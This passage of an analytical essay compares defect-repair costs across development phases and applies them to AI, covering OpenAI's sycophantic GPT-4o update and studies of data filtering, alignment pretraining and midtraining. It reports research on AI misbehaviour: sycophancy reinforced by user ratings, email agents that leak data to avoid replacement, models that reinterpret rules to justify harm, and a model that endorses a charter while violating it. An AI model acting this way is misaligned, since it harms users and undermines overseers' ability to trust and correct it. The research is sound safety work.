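| Integration test | 0.51 hours | 0.14 hours |
| System test | 3.94 hours | 0.15 hours |

In the avionics projects, a fix in system testing took about 44 times as long as one in code review, but in the business software it took less than twice as long. The kind of system seems to matter a great deal. But these figures are averages, which a few very long repairs can raise, whereas the 2016 table gives medians. They also combine defects of every origin, so they do not isolate requirements errors.

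Derek Jones, who reanalyses software-engineering data, found a gentler rise in one safety-critical project. Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* plots about 7,000 defects against the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. The fitted curve has roughly this form:

fix time ∝ √(number of phases)

On this curve, a defect that goes unnoticed for four phases takes about twice as long to fix as one that goes unnoticed for one phase. Jones makes the simplifying assumption that all the phases are equally far apart, but expects the upward trend to hold under a better model. The project recorded every mistake, including many that took less than five minutes to fix.

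A study at Bosch is the most relevant to requirements analysis. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski examined 588 defects that engineers found over four and a half years in the system requirements for a hybrid car's voltage converter. Reviewers caught 509 of them in the requirements review. For most of the others, the engineers recorded how long it took to correct the requirement and everything that depended on it.

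| Where engineers found the defect | Average repair (hours) |
|---|---|
| Later work on the requirements | 3.4 |
| Design review | 5.4 |
| Module test | 16.5 |
| System test | 19.9 |
| Vehicle test | 22.7 |

The rise is nearly sevenfold, but the table covers only 76 defects in one project, and the product was not yet on sale. Inconsistent requirements took the longest to fix, at 29 hours on average, followed by incomplete ones at 17. One inconsistency involved 16 requirements from different documents and took 86 hours. STPA looks for both kinds of error, although Bosch's engineers found most of theirs by ordinary review.

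### The case for early work

Finding defects early could be worthwhile even if the famous ratios are wrong. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, argues that the cost of fixing a defect rises because later work depends on earlier work. Changing one sentence in the requirements can require changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

McConnell gives the example of a team that is 30 days from its deadline and saves time by adding printing to the code that draws the screen. Three months later the product still hasn't shipped, users want better printing, and the two functions have become so entangled that separating them is slow and risky. This can happen whether a team delivers everything at once or in small releases, since code depends on requirements in both cases.

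The argument is convincing that later fixes take more effort, but it doesn't establish how much more, because the amount of work that depends on a requirement varies and good architecture limits it. McConnell also cites data from Hughes Aircraft, where correcting a requirements defect took ten times as much effort in system testing as in requirements analysis. Menzies and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that the rise need not be exponential, or even continuous, which can be true even if the total increase is tenfold.

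Comparing total effort with and without early checks would avoid much of this dispute. Boehm describes a "fairly well-controlled" IBM study in which inspections saved a net 23 per cent of programmers' time during coding and reduced errors in operation by 38 per cent. Nichols also concludes that static analysis reduced total effort, though this relies on a model of how the projects would have gone without the tools. Both results are about checking designs or code, so they don't show that hazard analysis of requirements would save as much.

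To reduce the amount of work built on top of a mistake, McConnell suggests involving users early, building throwaway prototypes and delivering the software in parts, rather than writing a huge requirements document.

### What distorts the data

Defects found late may differ in kind from those found early. In Bosch's project, the requirements review caught all 85 wording defects, many of them cosmetic, but missed 9 of the 31 inconsistencies. The defects left for later testing therefore included a larger share of the expensive kind, and some of the sevenfold rise may reflect this rather than the delay. Differences in severity can also distort the comparison, and Menzies and colleagues didn't take them into account. These differences can be large. Boehm and Basili mention an analysis of nine IBM products in which about 0.3 per cent of the defects caused about 90 per cent of the downtime.

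The cost of finding a defect can also be mistaken for the cost of repairing it. If a ten-hour test reveals 20 defects, it takes half an hour per defect. If a later run reveals only two, it takes five hours per defect, a tenfold rise even if the repairs are just as quick. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that their method can exaggerate costs in this way. This would tend to make late defects look more expensive, so it is more striking that they found so little evidence that late defects cost more.

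Finding defects early takes effort too. Jones points out that people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try out working software. But some early checks cost very little. Boehm describes a TRW program that found more than 50 significant mismatches between parts of a design for less than $30 of computer time.

Defects that nobody finds have no repair cost, so they don't appear in the data. Some never do harm, so removing them early wastes money. Others do harm for years. The defect in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need had no repair cost until researchers discovered it.

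That case also shows why repair hours are a poor measure of the harm a defect does. Changing the label was fairly easy, but sick patients had already missed out on extra care. Repair may also be impossible. McConnell mentions two American space failures in 1999 in which software errors cost hundreds of millions of dollars and no one could reach the spacecraft to fix them.

### When early analysis pays for itself

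A manager deciding whether to pay for an analysis can put these considerations into a simple rule. Early analysis pays if

d × n × (L − E) + H > A

Here n is the number of defects that would otherwise need repair later, and d is the share of them the analysis finds. L is the cost of a late repair, and E the cost of an early one. H is the harm the analysis avoids, and A is the cost of the analysis. All the costs have to be in the same unit, such as days of work.

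Suppose there are 20 defects, and the analysis takes 30 days and finds half of them. An early repair takes one day, a late repair takes L days, and we ignore harm for now. The analysis then saves 10 × (L − 1) days of repairs, so it breaks even when a late repair takes four days. If late repairs take ten times as long as early ones, the analysis saves 90 days of repairs, a net gain of 60 days. If they take only a fifth longer, it saves two days, a net loss of 28 days.

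The rule depends on the difference between L and E, though people usually quote the ratio. The next table uses actual repair times for ten defects, counting a day as eight hours.

| Data | Early repair | Late repair | Saving on ten defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP requirements defects (medians) | 13 minutes | 24 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Avionics, code review and system test | 5 minutes | 3.9 hours | About 5 days |
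| Bosch, later requirements work and vehicle test | 3.4 hours | 22.7 hours | About 24 days |

None of these savings would make up for a 30-day analysis, not even the one from the avionics projects, with their 44-fold rise. The first row probably understates the saving, because the total depends on the average and the 2016 study gives medians. None of the rows includes repairs after delivery, which could cost much more, especially if customers have to send a device back. A shorter analysis could also save time overall. The study of Google's road-closure program took under four hours per flaw, including the repair, so it would easily save more time than it took if the late repairs took as long as Bosch's.

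Harm can matter more than any of this. If late repairs take only a fifth more work than early ones, the 30-day analysis is still worthwhile as long as it avoids harm equivalent to more than 28 days of work. One serious outage could do more harm than that. When the harm is uncertain, H should be its size multiplied by the reduction in its probability. For example, reducing the chance of a loss worth 10,000 days by one percentage point is worth 100 days. Someone who wants an analysis can justify it by choosing a large enough H, so it helps to calculate the H needed to break even and then judge whether it is believable.

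The value of d is also uncertain. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews catch between 31 and 93 per cent of defects, with a median of about 60, but the published STPA studies don't provide a comparable figure. An analysis saves nothing on the kinds of defect it can't find, however expensive they are to repair late.

*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) sets three conditions for applying the curve to data labelling: errors can be detected early, they can spread to later stages, and finding them later means more rework. The paper argues for checking labels early, but notes that the principle comes from software and manufacturing and may not apply to labelling. It proposes running identical checks at different stages of labelling to test this.

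## GPT-4o's April 2025 update and the argument that machine learning has no requirements stage

The figures on late repairs come mostly from projects in which engineers wrote requirements before building the system. Some people who work on machine learning say that their projects don't follow this order, which would leave no early stage in which to look for hazards. An update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a good test of this claim. The model had been in use for almost a year when the update made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

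### What OpenAI changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more technical explanation.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates within a year. Each involved new post-training, the phase in which a model learns wanted behaviour from examples and rewards. Developers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate the result. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, for instance on whether they are correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users.

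The April update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the reward for an answer is

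reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating

where w is the weight of the ratings. A user asks about a bad business plan. The main score is 8 for an honest answer and 5 for a flattering one, but users would rate them 2 and 9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer earns 6.8 and the flattering one 5.8. If w is 0.4, they earn 5.6 and 6.6, so training now favours flattery. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w would look harmless in separate tests and cause trouble in combination.

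OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights it gave its reward signals, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, this is specification misalignment. The reward favoured flattering answers, and a thumbs-up was a poor proxy for helpfulness. The written rule was sound, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the reward conflicted with it. Similarly, the delivery drone's reward seems not to have reflected its separation rule.

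### The tests that missed it

OpenAI checks each new model in four ways before launch.

| Check | What OpenAI reported | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | None specifically measured sycophancy |
| Experts trying out the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Some were more concerned about tone and style |
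| Safety tests | No failure mentioned | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it | It relied on ratings, preferences and usage |

The trial was a poor check on the reward because it counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign of success, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them. A more flattering model would tend to do well in both training and the trial.

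The experts' unease was the best warning OpenAI had. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch tests included none of this work. So the company had to weigh good test results against the experts' vague unease, and it chose to launch.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as OpenAI expected. Late that night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

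About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and flattery can be dangerous to some of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

### When could OpenAI have found the hazard?

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o had its own beginning, when developers were deciding what to reward. They could have stated the hazard of sycophancy then, even though it was far too late to analyse the model before its first training run. They had a written rule about sycophancy and had discussed the risk in this model, and it is common knowledge that people like to hear that they are right.

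A retrospective STPA of the update could treat "add user ratings to the reward" as one of the developers' control actions. The action is unsafe when users prefer answers that are bad for them and the ratings have enough weight to override the main reward signal. The corresponding requirement is that no change to the reward may make a sycophantic answer score higher than an honest one.

Developers could partly check that requirement before training. They could collect pairs of honest and sycophantic answers from existing models, score them with the proposed mix of rewards and see which answer in each pair scores higher. This wouldn't catch everything, because OpenAI suspects that other changes, such as those to memory, also played a part. OpenAI could also have used the pairs to start building the sycophancy test it lacked, then run that test on the finished model.

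So this update did have something like a requirements stage. It is harder to say whether machine learning in general has one. Five observations from people who build or assess these systems support the argument that it doesn't, though nobody cited here makes the whole argument.

### Data as the specification

Engineers verify conventional software by comparing its behaviour with a specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that machine-learning developers define the specification "inductively", by choosing a data set and a training objective. They ask what engineers can check a system against if nobody has written down how it should behave.

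Sculley, Holt and colleagues wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that people need machine learning in exactly those cases where they can't effectively express the behaviour they want as program logic without relying on outside data. An analyst who asks for the specification before anyone has collected the data may therefore find little written down. Even once they have the data, developers can train models on it that behave differently from one another, a problem known as underspecification.

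This is a good argument about specifications, but it has less force against requirements. Before anyone chose a label, the buyers of the health-care algorithm could have said that places should go to the patients who would benefit most. Analysts can look for losses and hazards at that point too.

The premise is also weaker in 2026 than in 2015, at least for language models, because several developers now write down how their models should behave. Microsoft, for example, drafted its code of conduct before training a model on it. But the data and rewards are still part of the specification, and GPT-4o's April 2025 update showed that they can override the written part. An analyst who reads only the written part could approve it and miss the fault in the reward.

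Kroll and Berzins mention a partial remedy of setting bounds within which anything the system learns will be safe. They warn that such guarantees rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. The remedy suits physical machines better than chatbots, since engineers can limit an aircraft's rate of turn but have no obvious equivalent for flattery.

### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues at Google also argued that no input to a machine-learning system is independent of the others. If the values of one input change, retraining may alter how much the model relies on all the rest. Changing the learning settings or how data is selected can have the same effect. They called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

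In one of their examples, a company replaces its old product numbers with new ones and gives the model both during the transition. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products, so its predictions for those products go wrong when someone later deletes the code that supplies the old numbers.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes feedback loops, in which a live model influences the data that will train its successor. These loops make it hard to predict a model's behaviour before release. User ratings of ChatGPT can create such a loop, because OpenAI can use ratings of the current model's answers to train the next model.

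All this still holds in 2026, because a neural network's behaviours still share the same weights. An analysis of one version's behaviour may therefore be little help in predicting the next version's. Testing each adjustment alone also misses their combined effects, and ten adjustments have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more.

A company releases only one of those combinations, though, and OpenAI tested the one it released. The interaction between changes may explain why GPT-4o became sycophantic, but the tests missed it because none of them measured sycophancy. The hazard also stayed the same across versions, so a test written for an earlier version would still have been useful.

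### Work that loops back

Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, studied how teams at Microsoft build AI into their products. They interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior roles, and received 551 survey replies. They describe the work in nine stages, from model requirements through collecting, cleaning and labelling data to training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. After evaluation or monitoring, a team may go back to any earlier stage.

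According to the textbook chapter *Data Science and Software Engineering Process Models*, data scientists often can't tell in advance whether a model can reach the accuracy they want, so they try many approaches and abandon most of them. Sometimes they revisit the goal itself. In many projects they build the model first, and the team designs a product around it only once the model works.

The first of Microsoft's nine stages is called "model requirements". Amershi and colleagues write that designers use this stage to decide which features are feasible and useful, and which type of model suits the problem, but they don't mention designers asking how the system could cause harm. So the teams had a requirements stage, but it apparently wasn't intended for finding hazards.

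Engineers return to earlier stages in other kinds of software development too. The 1970 paper behind the "waterfall" model, which people now associate with a rigid sequence of stages, allowed engineers to go back from design to requirements and suggested building a prototype first. Agile methods, in which programmers replan every few weeks, still include work on requirements in each round.

The chapter also reports that about half of the observed projects began with a plan for the whole product. Data scientists who built the model first often said they could have met further requirements if they had known about them earlier. The chapter recommends planning the system first when the stakes are high, as with software that advises judges on whether a defendant will reoffend. The premise is true, and probably always will be, but it supports expecting requirements to change rather than doing without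 them.

### No fixed use and no final version

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Engineers normally assess a system for the conditions it is meant to work in. A driverless car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its makers define an "operational design domain", the conditions it is designed for. General-purpose models have no such limits, and Khlaaf concludes that the number of possible uses has made their risks "intractable" to evaluate.

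Khlaaf's remedy is to assess the model separately for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, such as health, law and finance, and eight kinds of people involved, including the user and the people whose data trained the model. Combining these two lists alone gives 136 cases.

The sycophantic update partly supports this objection. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. An analysis in May 2024 might have missed that use. But by April 2025 OpenAI could observe it, so an analysis of the update could have included it.

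Some hazards also apply to almost any use. "The model endorses a harmful plan because the user likes it" is a problem in medicine, business and personal relationships, so an analyst can state it without knowing which of these a user will bring up. Still, a complete list of hazards seems unachievable, at least as much so in 2026, when companies also use these models as agents.

Khlaaf warns that for any use, alignment, in the sense of a system doing what its makers intend, is only one requirement, because such a system can still hurt people. For example, OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to be supportive, so an analyst has to ask what harm the model could do even if it achieved that aim.

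Finally, training continues after release. A general-purpose model has no final version, and its makers can alter its behaviour without training it, as OpenAI did by changing the system prompt. They also revise the rules for their models, as OpenAI has done with its Model Spec. An analysis done once before the first training run would soon be out of date.

### Repeating the analysis

Analysts can repeat STPA during a project, not just use it at the start. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) describe the last step as a reason to revise the system's controls and then repeat the process on the new design. Each change to a reward or data set could likewise have its own small requirements stage. The losses and hazards would mostly carry over from the previous round, so the analyst could focus on what had changed.

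Hong and colleagues argue that developers should do hazard analysis for every product that uses machine learning, however harmless it looks. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. Using GPT-4o to draft lists, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Finding hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

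One of the unsafe control actions they found is upgrading the chatbot's language model without a thorough analysis. In the accompanying loss scenario, data scientists trust the new version's improvements and don't properly check how it affects the rest of the system. OpenAI made a similar mistake on a far larger scale when it decided to launch the GPT-4o update.

The list of 50 hazards is less impressive than its length suggests. Leveson and Thomas recommend about seven to ten, and some of the 50 aren't hazards by their definition. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing safeguard rather than a state that leads to a loss. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three and didn't check whether any of the predicted problems occurred. They also warn that developers without safety training may do a superficial job.

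Still, speed matters, because an analysis has to be quick if developers are to repeat it for every update. It can be quick even without a language model's help. Google's analysis of its road-closure program took about 27 hours of work. At that rate, five updates a year would take 135 hours, and a company could spend several times as long on a system as complicated as ChatGPT without much difficulty.

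### Standards and the European code

Several standards and methods also place safety work before or throughout training. ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard from 2023, adapts the usual system and software life-cycle processes to AI. It keeps requirements definition as one of those processes and adds others for data engineering and continuous validation. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and has manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI components. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before agreeing on a full standard.

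AMLAS, a method the University of York published in 2021, guides engineers in building a safety argument for a machine-learning component. The engineers first set the component's safety requirements, then deal with data, training, verification and deployment. Imrie and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning version of AMLAS for their simulated delivery vehicle. AMLAS doesn't answer Khlaaf's objection, because it starts from a known use and hazards already identified. All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

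The European Union has gone further for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

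The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most advanced models, which the EU AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The chapter's main duties depend on the stage a model has reached.

| Stage | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Throughout the life cycle | Run lighter tests at chosen points, such as a certain stage of development or amount of computing |
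| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment and prepare a report that includes the model specification and system prompt |
| Before releasing a change that seriously undermines the earlier safety case | Repeat the full assessment and update the report |
| At least every six months, for the developer's most capable models | Update the report, with some exceptions |

The report must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ in their abilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it intends to add. This is the closest the code comes to requiring a hazard analysis at the requirements stage, because the developer has to think about a version it hasn't trained yet. But the code requires only a high-level description.

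The duties begin later than a safety engineer would like. Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, a model's life cycle starts with its large pretraining run. The life cycle includes all the developer's later work on the model, and the duties cover changes made after release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

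The code probably wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update, even if it had been in force. A developer must repeat the full assessment when it has reason to think that a change undermines its earlier safety case, for example because further post-training will materially change the model's tendencies. This trigger depends on the developer's judgement of what a change will do, and OpenAI's judgement was wrong. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance.

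Sycophancy also fits the code's categories badly. The four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as "strategic distortion", which hardly fits flattery that nobody planned. Developers must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health. But a systemic risk has to be specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can flatter people too.

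### Which premises the replies answer

Repeating the analysis deals well with two of the premises, that work loops back and that training continues after release, because developers can return to the list of hazards each time they change something. They have to decide in advance which changes require a new analysis. OpenAI's experience suggests including changes that look minor, since the company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

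It partly addresses the role of data. Analysts can examine a reward, a label or a data collection plan as a design decision, as the STPA of the update does with user ratings, but they can't read a million examples and deduce what a model will learn.

No analysis on paper can predict every interaction between changes, so developers have to test the combined model, but analysis can help them decide what to test. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy to its launch tests and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. A requirement written before the update could have led to both measures.

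The argument's strongest premise is still that a model has no fixed use. A company that builds a hiking chatbot can analyse that one product, as Hong and colleagues recommend, but the developer of the underlying model can cover only general hazards and the uses it knows about. Covering those is enough to make an early analysis worth doing, but not enough to show that the model is safe.

### The three questions

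People could have stated this hazard before the update's training began, and OpenAI's staff had already discussed it. But they couldn't have known whether this particular mix of changes would make the model noticeably sycophantic.

STPA would probably have led an analyst to the ratings without hindsight, because analysts using it routinely look for wrong or misleading feedback, as they did with Google's quota rightsizer. This again depends on including the developers in the control structure. It is also a guess, since no one appears to have done such an analysis of the update.

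OpenAI could probably have prevented the problem by giving the ratings less weight or leaving them out. The evidence is indirect, since the rollback reversed all the changes at once. Removing the ratings would also have lost useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A requirement to test every update for sycophancy would have let OpenAI keep the ratings and find out before launch whether they were doing harm.

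## Early and late repairs to language models compared

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version. If every version a developer has kept contains the fault, the developer has to repair the model. It can train the model further or redo training from an earlier phase onward. The phases are pretraining on a vast amount of general text, midtraining on selected documents, and then post-training. Pretraining usually takes most of the computing, so a fault that only a new pretraining run can remove is very expensive to fix if it is found late.

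Nobody has measured how the cost of fixing a defect in a language model changes with the phase in which it is fixed. But researchers have tried to fix the same fault, or similar ones, at different phases, and late repair is much worse for some kinds of fault than for others.

### Knowledge a model shouldn't have

The advantage of acting early is clearest for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, a keyword search found documents containing at least two suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, while a milder one used a small classifier to check some of them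 first.

The late remedy was circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The two remedies worked about equally well when the researchers simply asked the models questions. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text then quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models as ignorant as before. The filtered models even withstood 10,000 steps of training on the biology itself, over ten times as many as the models with late safeguards.

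Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained the relevant passage, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The two therefore work best together, although O'Brien and colleagues found an attack that defeated both.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Filtering was also ten times as robust to hostile retraining as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

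The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 per cent of the computing operations in training. A developer who discovers the need for the filter after training has to filter the data and train again, which takes over a hundred times as many operations as filtering at the start.

The ratio is much smaller in chip time. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of the same size on the same amount of text and put each run at about 20,000 chip-hours. The late repair then costs

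(20,000 + 2,880) ÷ 2,880 ≈ 8

times as much as the early one. Either way, the rise is steep.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers may not need to retrain it, since it can screen the inputs and outputs instead. If the company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so a late repair wouldn't change them.

### What a model expects an AI to do

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data keeps knowledge out of a model because precise facts come from a small number of documents. A propensity, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts. Removing bad examples may also leave a model less able to recognise what it should refuse.

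Tice and colleagues directly tested models' propensity to choose misaligned actions. Much of what people write about AI describes it deceiving or overpowering them, and a model might learn from this how an AI is supposed to behave. The researchers changed the pretraining text about AI, then gave each model thousands of scenarios based on articles and textbooks on AI safety, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The documents they added made up about 1 per cent of the training text and described AIs in situations like those in the article-based scenarios.

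| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the effect persisted after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AIs made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

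These figures probably overstate the change in the models' character. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model, at 45 per cent, barely distinguished the two options. The added documents may mainly have taught the models to recognise the option a safety researcher would approve of.

The experiment is more useful for comparing timing, because Tice and colleagues also tested adding the documents only near the end of training. After post-training, models trained throughout on documents about aligned AIs made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time. Models that received such documents only in the last 1 per cent of training did so 15.2 per cent of the time, with about a tenth as many documents.

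If chip time is proportional to the number of tokens, adding the documents throughout takes about 200 chip-hours and adding them at the end takes fewer than 40. The late repair takes less chip time and works nearly as well, so the usual curve, in which later repairs take more effort, doesn't hold here. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so a difference of two percentage points may be due to chance.

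Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only and adding material derived from harmful text after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the training. Some of this material explained why the content was harmful, some showed an assistant refusing a request, and one version marked unsafe passages with a warning tag. They trained a fourth group on safe text only.

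When the models generated text normally, those that started on this material after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest, and those that never saw it were the least safe. Starting at the beginning was best only with a search that discards drafts likely to lead to the warning tag. This search relies on a strong link between the tag and harmful content, and that link may take longer to learn. A developer would therefore need to know how the finished model will generate text before choosing when to introduce the material.

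The models that started training on the safety material earlier also received more of it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity. But more material didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

### Does the effect survive later training?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics and coding problems, but no safety training.

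On the original two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In ordinary chat, the two copies trained on documents about AI did about equally well, and no worse than the third. On agentic tasks, the copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may help by making alignment more prominent to the model. If so, the moral of the stories matters less than Tice and colleagues thought.

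Late training may have broader effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. This shows that alignment needn't be settled in pretraining, but not that acting late is better in general, because the study used a different remedy and different tests.

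### Teaching the specification before the examples

Midtraining can also teach a model the developer's rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model specification, then on conversations that complied with it.

The simplest experiment addresses the ambiguity behind goal misgeneralization. Two models were trained on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One had first been trained on a specification that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, while the other's specification attributed them to a liking for American things. The first model then favored cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The early documents determined which value each model learned from the same examples.

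Li and colleagues then tested models acting as company email agents. The models discover that they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it, such as by leaking company data. The table shows the share of cases in which they behaved badly.

| Model | Before | Examples with written reasoning | Midtraining and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

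The midtraining used 41 million tokens. Without it, developers would have needed 10 to 60 times as many later examples to get similar results. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the midtraining, so the early documents may save data without achieving anything that later training can't.

The wording of the specification also mattered. Some models trained on bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful acts. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases with bare rules, 12 per cent when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2 per cent when they instead explained the reasons for the rules. Whoever writes the specification can apply this finding before training begins.

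### When the later examples are wrong or incomplete

Li and colleagues' later examples all agreed with the specification. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) examined what happens when later examples disagree with it. Its models had up to 110 billion parameters and were midtrained on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens.

The models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some had read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter based on fairness, and others about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. The researchers finally gave them cases where the two conflicted. They also repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. These are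 the results for the largest model after 190 million tokens of midtraining:

| Motive taught in midtraining | Followed it after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
| The lowest price | 92% | 46% |

The 164 examples outweighed a huge amount of training text. They made up only 2 per cent of the examples, but this is less strange than it sounds because the other 98 per cent gave no information about which motive to follow. Still, a real post-training set could easily contain a few hundred examples that conflict with the developer's specification.

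The charter-trained model now usually chose the cheaper crew, but talking to it wouldn't reveal the change. It could still describe the charter, and its answers endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The researchers also tested later training examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent. A 27-billion-parameter model improved less, from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the midtraining documents, leaving only descriptions. In a similar test with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less as their later training continued.

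Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In another model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when training on ambiguous examples followed it, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning on the same task followed instead and the model answered without reasoning first. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheaper crew.

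Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining complements a well-specified later stage but doesn't make up for a poorly specified one. Their evidence is limited because the main task is artificial, they mostly trained each model once, and AI companies may have better methods. They also cite an Anthropic study in which the benefits of reading about a constitution did persist through reinforcement learning.

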